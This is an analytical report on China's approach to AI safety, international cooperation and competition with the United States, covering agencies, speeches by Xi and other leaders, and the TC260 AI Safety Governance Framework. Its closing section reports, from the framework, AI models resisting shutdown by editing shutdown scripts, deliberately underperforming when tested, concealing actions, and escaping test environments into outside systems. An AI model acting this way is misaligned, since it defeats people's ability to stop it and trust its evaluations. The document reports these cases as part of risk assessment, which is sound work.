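# Does China take AI safety seriously, want international cooperation, and aim to overtake the United States? The evidence and its reliability

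## What is in dispute, and who decides AI policy in China?

China and the United States lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what China's rulers intend to do with it. The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) issues many AI plans, rules and speeches, but its leaders argue in private. Outsiders have to infer their intentions from what they publish, pay for, permit and forbid.

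The disagreement concerns three claims:

1. The party-state takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, including loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.
2. It is open to international cooperation on those dangers.
3. It is not running a state-led drive to overtake the United States.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

People often accept or reject the three as a package, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

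A government can fear AI and still race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows why with a hypothetical case about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. In this case, American officials are close to building superintelligence and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and gain overwhelming military power, which they consider no better than losing control of the AI. Officials who care only about their state's survival will go ahead despite believing the warnings, because they see stopping as the greater risk. The same reasoning could also lead leaders in Beijing to race if they made similar estimates about the United States.

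A government can also be willing to talk about AI risks without fearing them. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks from a summit in Britain. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Even a government that thought the dangers imaginary would have had reason to sign. A government that fears AI may still refuse an agreement, because inspectors who check compliance could also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this problem the main reason arms control is rare.

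The third claim can be true for a reason that undermines the first. Leaders who doubt that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive soon have no reason to race for it and little reason to fear it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Believer argued that because prominent Chinese thinkers warn of existential risk, they must consider transformative AI possible. Evidence of concern about safety can therefore also be weak evidence that China is racing.

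The answer also depends on what counts as a drive to overtake. Catching up is a different aim, and Sheehan judged in 2024 that China's leaders worried about falling further behind the United States at least as much as they worried about safety. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to keep a general technological advantage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete along other lines of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy focus. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination, but the third claim is about the state, so a founder's ambition counts against it only to the extent that officials direct it or pay for it.

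### How the claims enter the American argument

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow AI progress. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, responded the next day that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump gave much the same reason for playing down the need for government checks.

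Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reported an argument he kept hearing from people concerned with AI safety. They said America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can do so only if China does too, and China will not, so America cannot. Many people in the industry used this argument to defend American strategy to him just after saying they were not China experts. Amodei shared some of this worry in his slowdown proposal. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that he warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

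Critics reply that this misreads China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find no obvious sign of a race in China's public statements and actions, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also warn that Beijing may start racing if the American story of a race takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that story to 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan that alarmed American technology and defence circles. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

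The premise about China needs its own evidence, because who promotes a story does not determine whether it is true. One of the works Rendall and colleagues cite for the premise is the ChinaTalk debate. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, but cautioned that the arguments reflected early 2025 and that a centralisation of resources or a change of tone could change the assessment, so the debate is weak evidence for a judgement about late 2026.

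Katzke and Futerman need less from the facts about China. They take the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that on these same assumptions a race would bring a high risk of war, of loss of control, and of an extreme concentration of power at home. The two states therefore face a trust dilemma: each prefers mutual restraint, and each will race only if it expects the other to. (In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does.)

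In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even verification that is far from perfect could therefore be enough. But if the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much each state trusted the other to hold back.

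The three claims bear on the numbers assumed in the model. Leaders who take loss of control seriously will put a low value on winning alone. Evidence that China is not racing raises American estimates of *p*, and openness to cooperation affects whether the two governments can arrange the monitoring that keeps *p* high. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they assume, rather than argue, that states are rational and informed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also looks to national self-interest as a route to a moratorium, so its argument depends on how governments, including China's, see their interests.

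### Who makes the decisions

Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, is at the top, with the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps the agencies in China and the United States, and describes China's system as fragmented by design. Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science, He Lifeng handles finance and trade negotiations with the United States, and Zhang Guoqing manages industry. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues national programmes such as AI Plus, a 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and public services.

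Below them, several ministries and agencies divide the work.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and algorithms; clears generative AI services before public release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, computing infrastructure and investment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy and technical standards |
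| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and shapes innovation strategy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy, without authority over the domestic agencies |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports and trade measures; the NDRC can step in on sensitive cases |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and state-security risks |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices cybercrime and network security |
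| People's Liberation Army | Tracks commercial breakthroughs for military use through its own channel |

The balance of power among these bodies shifts. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), the science ministry led from 2017, the CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020, and the NDRC gained influence after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the economy weakened. In their account, leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The order in which agencies sign a major regulation is one sign of their rank, and the NDRC signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

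Those rules also show how people outside government can influence policy. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, large companies (Baidu in particular) lobbied quietly, and the final text included many of the suggestions. Sheehan thinks that senior Chinese academics often have more influence on policy than their American peers, because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Two of the most prominent are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

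Local governments compete for companies and for Beijing's approval, and turn its slogans into targets. Liaoning Province, for instance, responded to AI Plus with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. State-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a large state-affiliated think tank on information technology, provide much of the technical expertise for testing models. Some of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes but does not test models itself.

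As a result, the people who understand frontier models cannot give orders, and no Chinese agency has both the skill to evaluate frontier risks and authority across the ministries. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too. The gap makes Beijing's intentions harder to infer. A friendly statement from the foreign ministry does not commit the security services, and slow action on frontier risks may come from rivalry among agencies as easily as from indifference among top leaders.

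### Which documents carry weight

Chinese documents differ greatly in how firmly they commit the party-state. The ranking below is approximate and runs from the firmest to the weakest.

| Kind of document | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature passes it; it binds everyone | Cybersecurity Law |
| Regulation | The State Council or its agencies issue it; it binds companies | Generative AI measures, 2023 |
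| Party decision | It directs officials, though courts do not enforce it | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Plan | It sets goals and steers budgets and careers | AI Plus, 2025 |
| Standard | Often voluntary on paper, but it gives companies a route to compliance | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Non-binding framework | It offers guidance and a shared vocabulary | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 |
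| Speech | It signals priorities; its weight depends on the speaker | Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session |
| Expert opinion | It binds nobody, but may reach policymakers | A 2021 paper on AGI risks by the scientist Gao Wen |

In the middle of the table, legal force and political weight don't match. A party decision has no legal force of its own, yet ministries and legislators take their direction from it, and a speech by Xi can influence officials more than a technical standard can. Wording from a lower-ranked document can also reappear in a higher-ranked one. Sheehan traces a call to keep AI always under human control from a 2021 document by the science ministry's expert committee to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023. He treats the 2021 document as soft law from a single ministry.

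Brief phrases in high-ranking documents leave room for dispute, especially because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security. Analysts therefore read the commentary that follows. When the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for an AI safety oversight system, an official explainer mentioned employment and privacy, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, came closer to the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. A similar argument arose in November 2026 over an article on AI and human survival in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considered the article's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet, but notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

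### Cheap talk, costly signals and diagnostic evidence

A document's rank shows how much it commits the party-state to do. Judging what its leaders believe requires three more concepts. *Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make without consequence, whatever he intends. A *costly signal* is an act that would burden a government that lacked the intention the act appears to show. *Diagnostic evidence* is evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, and the bigger the difference, the more it should change an observer's mind.

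Suppose a man tells his wife that he has given up smoking. His words are cheap talk, since he could say them even if he still smoked. If he gives her 500 dollars to keep if he ever smokes again, he sends a costly signal, because a man who meant to carry on would lose the money. Going without a cigarette on a ten-hour flight is not diagnostic, since smokers abstain on planes too. Turning one down at a party where he always used to accept is diagnostic evidence that he has quit.

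Governments usually take some risk when they make public statements. Katzke and Futerman count a public promise of restraint as a weak commitment because a state that breaks it loses credibility, but they doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that believes its survival is at stake.

Beijing's answer to Amodei in September 2026 reveals little about its AI ambitions. The foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who said both American positions were aimed at containing China. A government would reject a slowdown that came with a chip embargo against it whether or not it was racing for superintelligence. Zhuang and Sheehan (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that China's technology and policy communities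 were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

An action that requires a government to sacrifice something can still be weak evidence for some claims about its motives. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then had to wait months for the CAC to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing it to the general public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic reasonably cites the delay as evidence against a race, because a government determined to win above all else would have allowed the release sooner. The delay is much weaker evidence that officials feared losing control of AI, because the CAC's main concern in reviewing chatbots was what they might tell users about politics.

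## What have China's leaders said about the dangers of AI?

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of AI risks "beyond human control". Three years later Xi Jinping used similar language at a conference in Shanghai. Over that period, increasingly senior officials warned about AI, up to the top of the party, but their warnings did not become more specific, and no leader publicly named an agency that should act on them.

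| Date | Speaker | Audience | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | UN Security Council | Risks beyond human control; autonomous killing |
| July 2024 | Party leaders, in the Third Plenum decision | Officials across China | None; a call for AI safety oversight |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | Reckless competition among countries |
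| April 2025 | Xi | Politburo | New risks, unspecified |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | "Risks and challenges"; need for human control |
| January 2026 | Xi | Politburo | "Related risks" of future industries |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi | Scientists and officials, Beijing | AI's "double-edged sword" effect |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi | Chinese and foreign guests, WAIC | Loss of control; malicious use |
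| 30 July 2026 | Politburo | Officials across China | None; a call to improve AI governance |
| October 2026 | Ding | Foreign executives, Beijing | None |

### From an ambassador to the premier

Zhang Jun told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He asked countries to evaluate AI systems throughout their life cycle, so that people can always "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and later statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. No higher-ranking leader has since described the problem as concretely in a published text. But Zhang spoke for the foreign ministry, so his words did not commit the agencies that regulate AI.

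The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 had more force because it was an instruction to officials. The party's leaders called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that they classed AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Xi and other members of the Standing Committee also edited the official study materials on the decision. *AI Policy in China* reports that these materials stress looking ahead to prevent risks and keeping them as small as possible.

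That August, The Economist read the decision as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the fears of AI "doomers" seriously. The document partly supports this reading, since it lists AI alongside things that can cause mass emergencies. But the sentence on AI doesn't specify a danger, and a party worried mainly about unrest, fraud or leaked data could have written the same line. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes these years more modestly, saying that AI safety became a potential policy priority but ranked below economic growth.

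Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Standing Committee, told the Davos forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. He wanted rules under the United Nations so that AI would become what he called a treasure cave and not a Pandora's box. The danger he named was rivalry between states, though his remarks are sometimes quoted as a warning about AI itself. China was then behind the United States and under American chip controls, so it had a reason to call the competition reckless whatever its leaders thought about the technology.

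Three months later the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert briefs the party's top two dozen officials, and then Xi speaks. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brought opportunities and risks that China had not faced before. He told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

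The expert was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. That July he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. The party has not published what he told the Politburo in April, so it is unclear whether he gave the same warning there, and even his July talk had only one slide on safety and governance.

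Li Qiang, the second-ranked leader, opened the same Shanghai conference. He said AI's risks had "drawn widespread attention" and society needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, according to SpaceDaily. He also said people should always control AI. Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, found his main messages very similar to those in his speech there a year earlier. The full speech covered some of these subjects in more depth than the summary, which is all the government published.

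### Xi's speeches of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Xi addressed China's scientists in the Great Hall of the People, with the whole Standing Committee present. The last of his six points about science policy was ethics and security. He said that frontier technologies such as AI were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "becoming increasingly apparent". He asked for better risk assessment, early warning and emergency response, and for stronger protection of critical facilities. The full passage appears in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that Xi's tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

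Nine days later Xi attended WAIC for the first time and gave the keynote, his longest public statement on AI. The official English text is Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). In the second of his four "observations", he said countries should take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

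About 180 of the roughly 1,370 words in the speech's official English version deal with risk and control. Some 275 describe what China has done or will do for other countries, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, a weather-warning system for 30 states, and the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Another 200 or so cover innovation, open source and China's own AI industry. The paragraph on risk ends with a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) reads this as a dig at the United States.

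Little of the language on risk was new. Xi had asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025, and his Global AI Governance Initiative had included the phrase about keeping AI always under human control since 2023. The exception was his reference to "loss of control", which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes in DigiChina's *Forum* as his first known mention of such risks specific to AI.

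Arcesati adds that Xi had already raised loss of control in January 2026, when the Politburo studied future technologies broadly. The official summary of that session, which the American think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), contains only an instruction to "guard against related risks" and doesn't mention loss of control. She may have had a fuller text, since the party releases summaries first and sometimes publishes the speeches later. Other sessions known only from a summary, including the one of April 2025, may also have included remarks that the summary left out.

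It is also unclear what Xi wants to keep under control. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s Chinese officials called technology "controllable" when the state controlled it and did not depend on foreigners for it. From the early 2020s some documents used the word for human control over AI, and it can now also refer to industrial systems that malfunction. "Loss of control" has a similar range of meanings. The words Xi added in 2026 are therefore vaguer than the 2023 phrase, which clearly refers to human control.

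Even so, Xi tied the danger to the pace of progress. In a more literal translation that Sheehan supplies, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve. This link is weaker in the official English, and it fits runaway AI better than a faulty production line. Sheehan thought it a striking way to close a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign businesses. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share Western researchers' worry about systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers. MIRI also seems to have become less sure of its reading. In the July version of its memo, it introduced the passage by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". By October it had removed that description but kept the quotation from Xi.

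### Words for foreigners and words for officials

If leaders raised AI's dangers mainly to impress foreigners, their warnings should be stronger abroad than at home. The record partly fits this. Zhang spoke of a stop button at the Security Council. Arcesati reports that Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January 2026, but about future technologies in general, and that he is first known to have used the term for AI in particular at an international conference. Nine days earlier, he had asked for much the same safeguards when speaking to scientists, but without using the term. On 30 July the Politburo met to set economic policy for the rest of the year. It told officials to carry out AI Plus and improve the "AI governance system", according to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). The published line on AI mentions no risk.

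China also had a motive for talking about AI's dangers. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, treats the conference as part of a pitch for leadership in global AI governance. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. She argues that as the models near the frontier, China gains more from showing foreign audiences that it shares their worries. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

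But leaders do not always stress danger to foreigners. In October 2026 Ding met the foreign executives and academics who advise Tsinghua University's business school, including Tim Cook. He spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) mentions no particular danger. Xinhua, the state news agency, also cut some of the warnings from its English reports. *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), its report on the 8 July speech, omits the line about the double-edged sword. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) keeps human control but omits early warning and loss of control. Editors cut text for many reasons, and the full WAIC text was available in English the same day. Still, a propaganda effort built around Xi's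 fear of AI would have been unlikely to cut his strongest warnings.

Xi's most consistent request is for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He made it to the Politburo in April 2025, to scientists on 8 July 2026 and to the world on 17 July. He first made it in a closed session, so it was probably not meant for a foreign audience. But he may not have been thinking of runaway AI. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with "content risks", meaning output that breaks the state's rules on information. It also covered some data security, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

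### Does the pairing with development empty the warnings?

Sceptics object that Chinese leaders almost never mention safety without also mentioning development. A leader who routinely pairs the two will bring up safety in any long speech on AI, whether or not he is worried. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the habit back at least to 2014, when Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The generative AI rules commit the state to "equal emphasis" on the two. At WAIC, Xi wished for a "fine steed of AI" that gallops with both speed and stability.

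The objection is right that leaders' speeches follow a formula, so the informative parts are those where the speaker departs from it. Lu says that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks or in a brief catch-all reference. At WAIC, Xi devoted the second of his four points and part of his conclusion to it, and he used a term for the danger that he was not known to have applied to AI before. These departures are real but small, and on 8 July safety was still the last item on his list.

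Those who disagree with the sceptics usually reply that party language guides what agencies may do. Sheehan says people throughout the system quote Xi to advance their own aims, and that tying a proposal to his words helps in a dispute over regulation or an application for a large grant. A researcher who wants money to test models for loss of control can now cite Xi. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also in DigiChina's forum, expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

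Officials also influence what leaders say. "Inherent and secondary risks" became prominent in a technical framework that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2025, and Xi adopted it the following year. His speech may therefore have endorsed work that officials had already begun. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. It is hard to tell whether the regulator was responding to Xi, because Chinese standard-setters had warned of catastrophic AI risks a year before he spoke at WAIC.

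Pairing development with security also helps officials justify doing little. Webster thinks the government insists on both but hasn't yet decided how to balance them. If so, an agency can cite Xi in support of either. Alvin Wang Graylin found that people close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information when asked during the week of Xi's speech (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies. His co-author Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

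Xi did not say who was responsible for preventing loss of control. Triolo and the China technology analyst Samm Sacks discussed that question in Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded shortly after the conference. They considered the internet regulator (the CAC), the economic planning commission (the NDRC) and a body that does not yet exist.

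## What does "AI safety" mean in Chinese official documents?

China's leaders have not defined the dangers they warn about, but the agencies below them have published long lists of them. These lists show what officials mean by *anquan* and how much of it concerns AI that causes a catastrophe or escapes human control.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from enemies). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so translators have to choose. China's main document on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes national standards. Both names contain *anquan*, but the official English is "safety" in the document's title and "security" in the committee's name. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024), an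 article in the state-run China Daily, called the first version a framework on AI "security" when it came out. Depending on the translation, a foreign reader could expect the document to be about keeping AI under control or about cybersecurity.

Chinese officials use "AI safety" broadly, to cover both technical faults and political threats. In September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Two months earlier, Chinese authorities had begun building an AI safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). China Daily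 reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

The newest version of the framework even includes a risk that does not come from AI. Under supply-chain *anquan*, it lists the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut others off from chips, software and tools. This is a danger to China's AI industry, and the phrase clearly refers to the United States. The word *anquan* in a title therefore reveals very little about what officials have in mind, which becomes clear only from the items listed under it.

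### The China Media Project's argument

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western readers had wrongly assumed China shared their concerns because it used the same word, "safety." The people he criticized included Sheehan, who had argued that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents was beginning to include foreign worries about existential risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

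Colville's main example is a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had taken it as a sign that developers in both countries agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville compared it with standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which list 31 main "safety and security" risks for developers to guard against. The first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. One of the bodies that drafted the standards also helped write a set of sample test questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

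Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standards. Colville infers from this that the standards are a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety. He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and returned stock statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some and also praised official projects in the region.

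His account of the standards is convincing, and the people he criticises accept much of it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks.

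The inference from the standards to the pledge is weaker, because a company can help write rules on political content and also mean what it signs about catastrophic risks. The chatbot answers show that developers apply the political rules, but not what else they test for. Colville himself acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones and that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

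Kevin Xu, founder of the American technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital, told AFP that China's and the United States' AI safety issues have "more similarities than differences" (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

Official lists of AI risks can help settle whether the agreement is only in wording. If it were, the lists would contain few dangers unrelated to the party's hold on power. A model that hides its abilities from testers is one such danger, because it would worry engineers under any government.

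### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024, each time during China's Cybersecurity Week.

| Version | Released | Who organised the drafting | Notable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Principles, a broad survey of risks, general countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | The national computer emergency response centre | Open-source models, weapons knowledge, effects on jobs, a scheme for grading risks |
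| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Deception, resistance to shutdown, recursive self-improvement, an appendix on AI agents |

The CAC guided the work, and outside experts did much of it. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore good evidence of what China's technical advisers think and what the CAC is willing to have published under its guidance, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

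The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Version 2.0 proposed grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reported that a draft was out by July 2026.

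#### How the drafters sort the risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from use and misuse, including cyberattacks and accidents with robots. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, culture and the environment, and they include the possibility that AI escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds the same three classes in the first two versions. It likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

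Political content appears throughout the scheme. Among the inherent risks, the drafters worry that poor training data will damage a model's "values alignment" or lead it to produce illegal information, and that attackers will trick it into producing such information. In China, illegal information includes political speech. "Alignment" here can mean obedience to the state's rules on content, whereas Western researchers usually mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Colville's warning about shared words applies to this passage.

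#### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The framework has covered catastrophic misuse since Version 1.0, which mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* said that version gave frontier risks "substantial treatment". Version 2.0 went into more detail, warning of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It singled out retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers, as one route to that loss of control. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training modern AI inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

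Higher-ranking documents have covered AI risks less consistently. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control which said that risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first central government policy document to single out that danger (*AI Safety in China #24*). The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suspects that the paper singled out chemicals to advertise a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just co-hosted, and notes that Chinese government bodies had raised the biological and nuclear dangers elsewhere.

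#### Open-weight models

Chinese developers have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. It warns that a flaw in one model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposes little in response beyond better assessment of how flaws spread.

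Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. The same paragraph also faults closed models because the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are fair. Presenting them together also suits China, whose companies publish their models, because it implies that closed models have weaknesses too.

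#### Deception, shutdown and self-improvement

According to Geopolitechs, the loss-of-control risk in the first two versions was that an AI might become self-aware. Version 3.0 turns to things that models have reportedly done. It lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" as an inherent risk of models and explains it in a separate box, with examples attributed to industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and got into real outside systems. Version 3.0 says such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt an AI system and whether safety tests can be trusted.

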